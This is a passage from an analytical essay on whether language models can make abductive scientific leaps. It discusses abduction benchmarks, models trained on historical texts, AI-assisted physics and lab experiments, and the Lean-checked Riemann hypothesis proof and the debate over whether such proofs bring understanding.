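All this rests on one discovery by one person, and other discoveries went differently. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, use Max Planck's work on the light that hot objects give off. Classical physics assigned the same average energy, kT, to every frequency at which light can vibrate inside a hot cavity (T is the temperature and k a constant). There is no highest frequency, so the total came out infinite. Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy with light only in packets of size hν, where ν is the frequency and h a new constant. The average energy then becomes

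$$\langle E \rangle = \frac{h\nu}{e^{h\nu/kT} - 1}.$$

When an energy packet is a tenth of kT, an oscillator's average energy is 95% of the classical value. When the packet is ten times kT, the average is about 0.05% of the classical value, so the high frequencies contribute almost nothing and the total is finite. Planck reached this result using a method of counting arrangements that he had reluctantly taken from Ludwig Boltzmann, without any bodily sensation to guide him.

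Balani and Panda suggest that models lack something else, a physical penalty that grows with the size of a system's error and eventually forces it to give up a rule. They show that a model's uncertainty about the next token depends only on its weights and the text in front of it, so it carries no information about whether the answer is true. That is correct, but a person's confidence also depends only on what is in their head. A scaffold can also penalize error, since the model has to use more tokens when Lean rejects a proof. Balani and Panda write that Planck had no data to compress, but he found his formula in October 1900 by adjusting an older law to fit new infrared measurements, and only derived it from packets of energy two months later. Planck's case still counts against Zahavy's view, but it is weaker support for their own theory.

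Even general relativity can be derived without Einstein's elevator thought experiment. Balani and Panda describe a reply to Zahavy by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction, starting from special relativity, quantum field theory and a massless particle that carries gravity. Nobody could have done this in 1915, because quantum field theory didn't exist yet.

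Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, accepts that bodies matter for much of science but denies that every abductive step requires one. He describes a model that looked at a figure from a paper on gravitational waves and proposed that its central mathematics was the same as that used by cosmologists to map mass from the distorted shapes of galaxies. The model then verified the match. Farmer calls this identity abduction, the inference that two structures from different fields are the same object. He has proposed a blinded benchmark for this ability but hasn't run it. He says a single episode can refute a universal "cannot" and give reason to test a mechanism, but can't show how often or how reliably models do this. Both pieces of mathematics already existed, so this also isn't quite the ability Zahavy has in mind.

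The elevator example has a simpler problem, because the fact it explained, that everything falls at the same rate, had been in books since Galileo, and the equality of inertial and gravitational mass was also in print. Einstein had never been inside an elevator in deep space, so he must have worked out what the physicist would see from the mechanics he knew. A model can do that reasoning in words. Einstein also had an error to work on, because Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance and special relativity forbids this. Zahavy agrees that a model could spot such a contradiction between theories, and says only that finding the repair is harder. That is surely true, but difficulty alone isn't a structural barrier. Gangloff, who extends Zahavy's argument to mathematics, ran into much the same problem.

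### Controlled tests of abduction

What models are able to do can't be settled from history, so several groups have built tests. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tests whether models can drop the obvious answer when the conditions rule it out, which is one component of the jump. In one puzzle, a hidden set lies between a visible starting point and a visible end point. With no further conditions, the natural answer is that the set has one element. The puzzle then limits the set to at most three elements and requires an operation on it that moves something, undoes itself when repeated, and keeps the element linked to the starting point in place. The answer is now three elements, one that stays in place and two that swap.

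Shi and colleagues first checked that models preferred the obvious answer. Without the conditions that excluded it, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave that answer in 106 of 108 trials. With the conditions, they were right in 159 of 162. Across all fourteen models, the excluded answer appeared once in 13,300 attempts. Some of the weaker models failed mainly because they reached the token limit. When the limit was raised from 12,000 to 18,000 tokens for four of them, correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432, so this part of the shortfall was an affordance gap.

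Models can evidently move beyond their first idea. But someone else wrote the conditions for them, whereas Einstein had to find his own. Shi and colleagues leave the task of finding conditions for later work.

Elenchos, from *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026), is closer to what a scientist does, because the model has to name the hidden cause. The researchers give a model a small system of formal rules, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal language for describing computation), and a second system whose rules they may have altered. The model has to decide whether anything changed and, if so, what. Models often noticed a change but struggled to say which rule was responsible. When several changes interacted, they often found only some of them. More thinking time helped a little, though the researchers call that finding preliminary.

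Explaining an anomaly is harder than noticing one, because it requires thinking of possible explanations and finding cases where they predict different results. If a doctored calculator gives 3 × 4 = 13, that one result shows that something is wrong. But the calculator may be adding one to every product, only to products of an odd and an even number, or only to products above ten. Trying 3 × 5 and 2 × 3 would show which of these rules it follows.

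Tests with invented rules also help answer an older objection, that models only appear to reason abductively. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues that a person who sees smoke infers a real fire, whereas a model produces "fire" because the two words often occur together. A newly altered rule has no such association in the training text, so a model that identifies it correctly must have used the evidence. Models sometimes identify such rules, which the objection can't explain.

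Language models don't form hypotheses reliably. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, Salimi, Adim and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research, ran a benchmark study, and judged abductive reasoning in language models to be at an early stage. Balani and Panda report that Sun and Saparov (2025) tested models on made-up worlds. The models proposed good, simple hypotheses when the worlds were simple, but did much worse as the worlds became more complicated. Examples in the prompt and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards didn't remove the decline. This is better evidence for a persistent gap than anything in the elevator story, but it covers only a few training methods, and the models predate the large improvements of 2026.

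### Predicting orbits without finding the law

A model can also predict something very well and have the wrong idea of why it happens. Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan demonstrated this in 2025, in *What has a foundation model found?* They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it could predict where the planets would go next. They then had it predict the force on each planet and looked for a formula that matched its answers. The correct formula is Newton's,

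$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model had learned something else. It gave different laws of gravity for different planetary systems, each wrong in its own way, as Science and Technology Daily's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026) describes.

A model can predict a planet's path well without Newton's law of gravity or any notion of force, because the path is nearly an ellipse. Once the model has worked out the ellipse's size, shape and timing from a few positions, it can continue the curve. Johannes Kepler could do this decades before Newton. Newton's law adds that the same force acts on other objects, including falling apples, which a table of ellipses doesn't show. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as an apple is, so by Newton's law it should accelerate about 60² = 3,600 times less,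 and it does.

Zahavy cites this experiment as a sign that induction finds shortcuts instead of causes. But the transformer was trained only to predict positions in orbits, so nothing in its training favored one law over many. Zahavy also cites a system by Wu and Tegmark that did recover conservation laws from simulated motion. Developers could reward a model for finding a single short formula that works for every system, so the failure looks like a gap in training. They may not want to do this, since *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) finds that AI in physics has been moving away from explicit formulas and towards networks that predict well without any simple principle behind them.

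According to Science and Technology Daily, Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the four researchers, considers the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture a real conceptual advance because the model that found it introduced some new, small-scale abstractions. He adds that the model was still combining ideas from the existing literature.

### Models trained on old texts

At the IISc event, Hassabis proposed testing this more directly by training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thought that the systems available when he spoke would fail and that passing was still a few years away.

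The test needs a model trained from scratch. Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 doesn't work, and according to *Lüshi-1840* (2026), Underwood and colleagues argue that retraining one on old texts doesn't remove its later knowledge either. Several groups have therefore trained models on old texts alone. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares some of them by the average number of bits they need to encode each byte of text. A lower number means the model predicts the text better.

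| Model | Weights | Text ends | Bits per byte, before cutoff | Bits per byte, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 |
| Llama 3.1 (modern) | 8 billion | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 |

Every model predicts text from after its cutoff less accurately, as expected if the cutoff is real. But a few leaked documents are enough to spoil the test, and they would barely change an average over a lot of text.

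It is hard to keep later knowledge out of a model trained on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English dated before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents, scientific journals and court cases. Some documents were misdated, and some old books had modern introductions. The team wrote a filter to catch these, but Talkie still learned that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933, and a little about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Training it to hold a conversation introduced more modern influence, because Claude, a present-day model, graded its answers.

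Old text is also lower in quality because it has to be scanned, and the scanning software garbles it. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on copies that people had typed out. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI-based scanning software reads the text more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts.

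Researchers also tested whether Talkie could learn to program, a skill nobody could have taught it in 1930. They gave it a few Python programs as examples and 100 tries at each new task. It solved a small share of the tasks, always with a single simple line or a slight change to one of the examples. In its best-known success, they gave it a function that encodes a message by moving each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

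Michael Hla came closest to Hassabis's test with GPT-1900, part of his Machina Mirabilis project. Hla trained it further on physics texts from before 1900 and then, according to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain. When given the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Science and Technology Daily reports that such moments did not lead to further progress and that the model mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without understanding how the phenomena were related. Hla had even supplied the elevator thought experiment. Leakage is also a concern, because the standard version of the base model includes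 some data from after 1900, according to the card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

These failures are weak evidence about current models, because Talkie was trained on much less text. Meta trained the small Llama model in the table on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. But ChatGPT couldn't do research in modern physics even with modern physics in its training data, so a similar model would be unlikely to invent relativity. Its failure would therefore tell us little, while a success would be informative only if no later physics had leaked into its training data.

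A 1911 cutoff is also too late to test Zahavy's argument, because the training texts could already include the jump to the equivalence principle. Einstein published that principle in his 1907 review and wrote about the bending of light in 1911. The model would still have to find the field equations, but Zahavy thinks a model could do that. A test of the jump would need texts that end before the 1907 review appeared.

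### The gluon formula

In February 2026 a model contributed to theoretical physics, on a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Physicists describe a collision between gluons by a number called an amplitude, which determines how likely each outcome is. They calculate it in stages. As jakubkrys explains in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, the first and easiest stage adds up all the diagrams of the collision that contain no closed loops, known as tree diagrams. The number of these diagrams grows quickly, from 25 for five gluons to 34,300 for eight.

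Each gluon spins in one of two ways, plus or minus. Physicists had long assumed that if all the gluons but one are plus, the diagrams cancel and the amplitude is zero. A group from the Institute for Advanced Study, Vanderbilt, Cambridge and Harvard, working with OpenAI, showed that the amplitude isn't zero when the particles' momenta align in a special way called the half-collinear limit. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes who did what. The physicists chose the problem and knew from earlier work by Edward Witten and others that this limit was worth studying. They calculated the amplitudes for small numbers of gluons by hand and got expressions that grew enormously with each gluon they added.

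GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions, found a pattern and conjectured one short formula for any number of gluons. A version of GPT-5.2 in a scaffold then derived the same formula independently and proved it after about 12 hours. The physicists checked the formula against a standard recursion that builds larger amplitudes from smaller ones, and against a theorem about what happens when one gluon's energy approaches zero. They have since used the approach for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

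In Peirce's terms, going from a few cases to a general formula is induction and the proof is deduction, so the whole result is consistent with Zahavy's view. He would say the abduction was people's suspicion about the half-collinear limit. Still, this kind of induction has a good record. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor guessed a similarly short formula for the case where two gluons have negative helicity. Others later proved it, and physicists have built on it since. If the next discoveries in the field are of the same kind, a lack of abduction may not hold models back much.

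### Choosing what to find out

The gluon formula needed no experiment, because everyone accepted the theory it came from and the only question was what that theory implied. Most scientific hypotheses have to be tested by measurement, and choosing what to measure is a skill of its own. Suppose a patient has one of eight equally likely diseases. A doctor who tests for them one at a time needs 4.4 tests on average, but only three if each test rules out half of the remaining diseases.

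*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) compared AI with doctors at this kind of task. The researchers turned difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulations in which the solver has to ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. Their system, MAI-DxO, got about 85% of the cases right, while generalist physicians got about 20% of those they tried. The physicians couldn't look anything up or ask colleagues, as they normally would, so the comparison probably overstates the system's advantage.

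Even so, the system was good at deciding what to ask next and when to stop. Research is harder, partly because the diseases in these cases already had names, so diagnosing them is the ordinary abduction that Zahavy accepts models can do. A simulated patient also answers at once and always has a result for any test the doctor orders, whereas an experiment may fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

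### Experiments that models designed

Three projects from 2025 and 2026 went on to real experiments. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Swanson, Wu and colleagues had a team of language-model agents design nanobodies, small relatives of antibodies, that would stick to new variants of the coronavirus. One agent led the discussion, others played an immunologist and a computational biologist, and another acted as critic. The researchers set the goal and gave broad feedback. The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of starting from scratch, chose software to predict which changes would help, and produced 92 designs.

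People then made the proteins and measured how well they bound. Two of the 92 bound better to a recent variant and still bound strongly to the original virus. This work normally involves screening many designs, so a 2% success rate isn't necessarily poor. The experiment shows that a model's plan can work in the laboratory, but it had no matching set of 92 designs by human specialists, so it can't show whether the agents designed better than people would have.

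Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also had to learn from its results. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked it for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It read the literature and proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away waste. It then suggested drugs and an experiment to compare them, which people carried out on cells in dishes, with untreated cells as the control. One compound worked. Robin analysed the data, proposed a second round, and found a drug that worked better, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. It also proposed measuring which genes the treated cells switched on, and the results pointed to a gene for a protein that pumps fat out of cells. Robin carried a hypothesis through two rounds of evidence, with people mainly doing the lab work, but the experiments don't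 show that ripasudil helps patients.

In the largest of the three, robots carried out the experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to make a protein more cheaply. The method mixes the contents of broken-up cells with nutrients and salts, and its cost depends on the recipe. GPT-5 designed batches of recipes, software rejected any that the robots couldn't physically prepare, and GPT-5 received the results. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the cost per gram was 40% below the best published figure. People still looked after the reagents and improved the procedure.

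The ingredients and the measure of success were known from the start, so this was exploration in Boden's sense. The test covered only one protein. It also shows how much the equipment matters. If GPT-5 had been limited to testing one recipe an hour, 36,000 recipes would have taken more than four years. The equipment largely removed the shortfall without any retraining, so the shortfall was an affordance gap.

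### Robots with less specialised hands

The Ginkgo robots move liquids between small wells, which machines have done for decades. But many experiments need somebody to dissect a mouse, align a laser or work out why a pump has stopped. A robot doing this work would have to handle many kinds of objects very reliably.

Errors accumulate in a long procedure as they do in a long proof. If each step works 96% of the time and one failure spoils the experiment, a 20-step procedure succeeds only 44% of the time. A robot that notices a dropped tube and fetches another will succeed more often, just as retrying helps with proofs. But a robot can't always retry, since it may have dropped the only sample. For now, models usually need a person to carry out delicate experiments.

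### How long experiments take

Better hypotheses and better robots would still leave the time that nature takes. A new drug needs ten years on average, Hassabis said at the IISc event, and he hopes to cut that to months or even weeks. Much of the ten years goes on waiting to see what a drug does to animals and people. Let w be the share of a project's time that goes on experiments. If AI makes the thinking a times as fast and the experiments b times as fast, the whole project becomes

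$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{1-w}{a} + \dfrac{w}{b}}$$

times as fast. Suppose w is 0.7. Even if the thinking takes no time at all, the project speeds up by a factor of only 1.4. Halving the experiments as well gives 2.9. To finish in a tenth of the time, the experiments would have to take a seventh as long.

A capable model can help mainly by reducing the number of experiments needed. If an animal study costs $1 million and one hypothesis in 100 is right, each success costs about $100 million. A model that is right one time in ten reduces this to $10 million. Even if the model were always right, one study would still be needed, because nobody would give the drug to patients based only on its prediction. More laboratories let researchers test more ideas at once, but they don't shorten experiments that have to wait for mice to age or trials that measure survival after five years.

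This limits any scientist, human or machine, so it isn't specific to language models, although slow experimental results also hold back the models' training.

Einstein also had to wait for a test. In 1911 he calculated that the Sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc, which astronomers could measure only during a total eclipse. A German expedition travelled to Crimea for the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and Russia interned the astronomers. Einstein's figure was wrong, and with the finished theory in 1915 he got about twice as much. British astronomers confirmed the new figure at the eclipse of 1919.

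## Understanding a result and choosing what matters

A model can be good at proving theorems without being good at explaining them or at choosing which ones to prove. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed its main checks within about a day of its release on 20 November 2026, but mathematicians are still trying to understand why it works. Someone also had to decide that the hypothesis was worth trying to prove.

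### What the hypothesis states

The zeta function adds up a power of every whole number or, equivalently, multiplies together one factor for every prime:

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n \ge 1} \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p\ \text{prime}} \frac{1}{1 - p^{-s}}.$$

The formula works when the real part of s is above 1, and mathematicians extend the function from there to the rest of the complex plane. It has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are easy to explain. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is the standard estimate (the integral of 1/log t from 0 to x), the hypothesis implies

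$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\log x}{8\pi} \qquad (x \ge 2657),$$

where the π on the right is the ordinary 3.14. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, so the estimate can be off by at most 1.1 million. (It is actually off by 38,263.)

Hardly anyone doubted the Riemann hypothesis. Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros, and that mathematicians had spent a century proving theorems that assume it. They mainly wanted a proof for the ideas it would contain.

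### What Alpöge released

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked with Buckmaster on the Euler equations, had been drawn to the problem since he was a student. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he started in an easier setting and steered the search towards another, where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says a key suggestion near the end came from Claude. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote, as quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026).

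The work took months of repeated attempts under expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) takes this contrast from Quanta Magazine. Choosing which setting to look in is close to what Gowers means by "nose", so Alpöge may have supplied the judgement that models find hardest. His four-page note is too short for outsiders to work out how far Claude would have got alone.

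The note came with about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. These files also prove a generalised hypothesis, which gives similar control over primes in sequences such as those ending in 7. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that Alpöge held back a written draft of more than 250,000 pages because he thought it would be wrong to dump such "slop" on other mathematicians.

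Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

The first was easy, because Mathlib already contained a short formal statement of the hypothesis. Roughly, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement also excludes s = 1, where the function has no finite value. A number theorist can check that this matches the hypothesis without reading the proof. Volunteers compiled the code, and two comparison programs confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November.

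*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check that also covers the generalised version. The theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas they depend on.

None of this explains the proof. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said, according to McBurnett.

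### Extracting the ideas

Mathematicians started to extract the ideas at once, mostly with the help of AI. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing a guide. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State produced a shorter one with Claude. These are the main versions so far:

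| Version | Length | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | 17 million lines | Nothing |
| Sernau's readable Lean proof | 300,000 lines | Nothing |
| Sernau's compact Lean proof | 76,000 lines | Nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide, second draft | 265 pages | Proofs of 13 hypotheses |
| Adriazola's account | 73 pages | Some steps, which it lists |
| Rubinstein's outline of the shorter proof | 45 pages | Detail |

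Cutts estimated that reading the original code would take more than 13 working years. At the same speed, the compact version would take about 16 working days. It is shorter than the 130,000 lines that agents needed to formalize a single textbook. Most of the original code was evidently not essential to the argument.

Someone who can read a proof in three weeks may still not see why it works. Rubinstein's guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates. It proves the estimates but relies on the 13 hypotheses for the main inequality, where most of the difficulty lies. Four days after the release, Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, judged that it was too early to say whether the proof's ideas would be useful elsewhere. Within ten days of the release, though, the company Axiom had extended the method to zeta functions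 for whole families of other number systems, assuming three published theorems that it hadn't formalized. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### Tao's five stages

In an August essay on mathematics and AI, Terence Tao starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and adds a requirement each time the goal proves too weak. He ends up with five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to accept it through refereeing and publication, and finally giving it a settled form in the textbooks.

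On 20 November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed that day's three results from most to least "digested". The first was a proof, readable by people and checked in Lean, that solutions of the Euler equations can break down without any outside force. The second was the same result for the Navier–Stokes equations, with a readable but incomplete write-up. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last, although that problem is the most famous of the three.

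Models are now strong at the first two stages, at least when they can use Lean. Without it, they can't reliably verify long proofs, so that shortfall is due to a missing tool.

Language models are much weaker at explaining. Tao finds their spelling and grammar nearly flawless, but he and First Proof's referees both complain that models dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the most interesting ones. In *Quanta Magazine*'s report on the six-sphere result, Mohammed Abouzaid calls the nearly 100-page paper, which Alpöge wrote using Claude, "so poorly written".

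Polishing a model's proof might not make it easier to understand. In a human proof, a clumsy notation change or an unusually careful lemma often marks where the author struggled, and Tao thinks these signs show readers where to slow down. A model removes them when it makes every step look equally easy. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he came to understand how Bourgain thought by working through such papers.

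A Lean certificate doesn't make an explanation correct, either. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written proof. The guides to the Riemann proof carry the same risk, since a model could describe an argument that differs from the one Lean accepted.

Models' weakness at explaining results looks mostly like a training gap, because developers can check a proof automatically but not an explanation. They could build a rough check by giving an explanation to a weaker model and testing whether that model can then prove variations of the theorem that it couldn't prove before, using Lean to check the proofs. But this would reward explanations that help weaker models, which might not be the ones that help people. Part of the shortfall is missing records. Tao complains that current tools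 reveal little about how they found a proof, and companies could fix that by publishing the false starts, as Anthropic did for its August work on the zeta function.

Publication depends on other people, so Tao thinks authors and their tools can't optimise it on their own. His rule of thumb is that people should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Models can still help referees. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the proof into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis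 itself.

The last stage is the slowest. Mathematicians restate a theorem in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one, and connect the result to the rest of the subject. Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, whom Axiom consulted, have been publishing a second version of the classification of finite simple groups with colleagues since 1994. Tao considers this stage the most valuable and the least open to AI, since it needs broad agreement among mathematicians. It does, but it also involves finding shorter proofs and more general theorems, and AI-assisted teams did both for the Riemann proof within ten days. Models already seem able to propose settled forms for theorems, though mathematicians may not adopt them.

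### Whether a proof has to give insight

Some critics think a proof must be understood to count as a proof. In 2025 the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said he wouldn't regard a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof: "I just don't care that that exists." *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, defends a similar view, that a proof should be something people can share, understand and learn from.

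De Toffoli and Duede's argument depends on what makes mathematical knowledge special. You can take an expert's word that a theorem is true, but following the proof lets you see for yourself. They accept that mathematicians often trust one another outside their own fields, but say that in principle anyone can go back and check the proof. A successful check in Lean is more like the expert's word, because it gives you an excellent reason to believe the theorem without showing you why it is true.

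This is a good account of what mathematicians want, but "empty" goes too far. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for whether a number is prime, though he could guarantee its answers only by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The guarantee now holds, even for people who will never understand the new proof. Checking the Lean code yourself is also possible in principle, and nearly possible in practice with the compact version.

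Long proofs raised the same difficulty before language models existed. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, thinks the link between proof and understanding has been weakening for 50 years. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check thousands of cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. A later computer proof about Pythagorean triples takes up 200 terabytes. Proofs made without computers can also take years to work through. After Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, other mathematicians took about three years to write out the details.

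But Perelman understood his own proof and could answer questions about it. When people say that nobody understands the Riemann proof, they may mean that readers haven't caught up or that the model never understood it either. The first is clearly true for now. We can only test the second by checking whether a model can do what understanding lets a mathematician do, such as answer questions about the proof, simplify it and adapt it to a new case. Dana Moshkovitz got useful answers about the Unique Games proof by questioning Astra, and Claude helped shorten the Riemann proof more than two hundredfold. This is decent evidence that the models have a working grasp of the proofs, although people directed the work and some of the shortening may only have removed repetition. A stronger test would be to weaken one of the theorem's assumptions and ask the model which lemmas fail. Lean could check many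 of the answers.

Williamson describes a case where mathematicians eventually understood a machine's result. He and his colleagues were studying a graph whose points are all the orderings of n objects, with a link wherever swapping two objects turns one ordering into another. They wanted the largest hypercube inside it. Overnight, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that found much larger hypercubes than they had found. They didn't know why the program worked, and spent several days "decompiling" it. This gave them a natural construction of hypercubes whose dimension grows like n log n, within a constant factor of the best possible. AlphaEvolve's task was only to maximise the size of the hypercube, so it didn't reward explanation.

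No result so far shows that the transformer architecture prevents understanding in this practical sense. If De Toffoli and Duede mean that understanding must happen in human readers, no improvement to a model could supply it directly, but that wouldn't be a limitation of the model.

### Choosing problems and conjectures

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) goes further and denies that theorems are the product of mathematics. He takes the idea from William Thurston, who said that mathematics produces clarity and understanding. Bessis's example is his own theorem about Garside categories, which are algebraic structures. He says the theorem was straightforward to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that "something like" this theorem should exist and finding a language to express it. Later mathematicians built on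 two of the definitions more than on the theorem. Yet his reputation rests mostly on a famous conjecture that he proved with the help of one of those definitions.

If Bessis is right, the results of 2026 mostly test the part of mathematics that matters less. Alpöge partly agrees. He thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts for the Riemann hypothesis, and he takes any serious difficulty as a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment".

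Choosing a problem is a separate skill from inventing a definition or a theory. People chose nearly all the famous problems that AI solved this year. Pagel counts 13 well-known problems claimed to have been solved in 2026, all with AI's help, compared with about three a year in the previous decade. But the count comes from a list of problems that people had already posed, so it can't show whether models would have thought of them. A person also posed the problem behind Claude's August paper on the zeta function.

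Models do often pose smaller questions. In that project Claude turned to a bound on the zeros off the line, and GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the gluon formula. Experts valued both results, but in each case people had already decided the purpose of the work.

Choosing a problem is harder when its value lies in what people will learn by solving it. Tao (2026) made this point about Navier–Stokes in early September, before OpenAI's announcement, writing that an answer would hardly change how we forecast the weather and that a mainly AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. A solver designed only to find the answer would not account for this loss.

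The best controlled evidence on whether models pose good questions comes from outside mathematics. Reviewers in an earlier experiment had rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 language-processing researchers one such idea each, from either a model or an expert, to carry out. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the idea, and other experts then judged the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell further than those for the experts' ideas on every measure, and the experts' ideas ended up scoring higher on many of them. The model is now very old, but the experiment shows that experts can overrate a question before anyone has worked on it. The METR staff's low opinion of the tests that newer models designed is consistent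 with this.

Machines can produce conjectures that mathematicians want to prove. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that compared measurements of networks and generated conjectured inequalities between them. One conjecture was that in any connected network, the average distance between two points is at most the size of the largest set of points with no direct links between them. Fan Chung proved it in 1988. Later versions of the program kept a new conjecture only if it gave a tighter bound than all the earlier ones for at least one stored network. People chose the measurements Graffiti used, but if such a simple program could make conjectures worth a mathematician's time, there is little reason to think a transformer can't.

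### How to measure the choice

A fair test would mix questions from models and mathematicians, hide where they came from, and ask experts to rate them. Some years later, the organisers would count how many had led to further work. If 5% of the mathematicians' questions and 10% of the models' did so, the test would need about 430 questions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence.

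AI solvers could shorten the wait. Organisers could give each question to a strong solver and drop any it settles at once. For the rest, they could check whether the answers make other open problems easier. This test would favour questions that help with existing problems and might miss one that starts a new subject. Researchers could instead train a model on mathematics up to, say, 2010 and ask it which open questions would prove most useful by 2025. That would be quicker, but later knowledge could leak into the training data, as it did with the models trained on old texts.

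For now, models' weakness at choosing what matters looks mainly like a training gap. Developers reward models for answering questions that someone else has set. Rewarding them for asking good questions is harder, because the value of a question may take decades to appear. Part of the weakness may be an affordance gap, because people usually give a model a problem and seldom give it the time and freedom to look for one.

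## How the forecasts have fared

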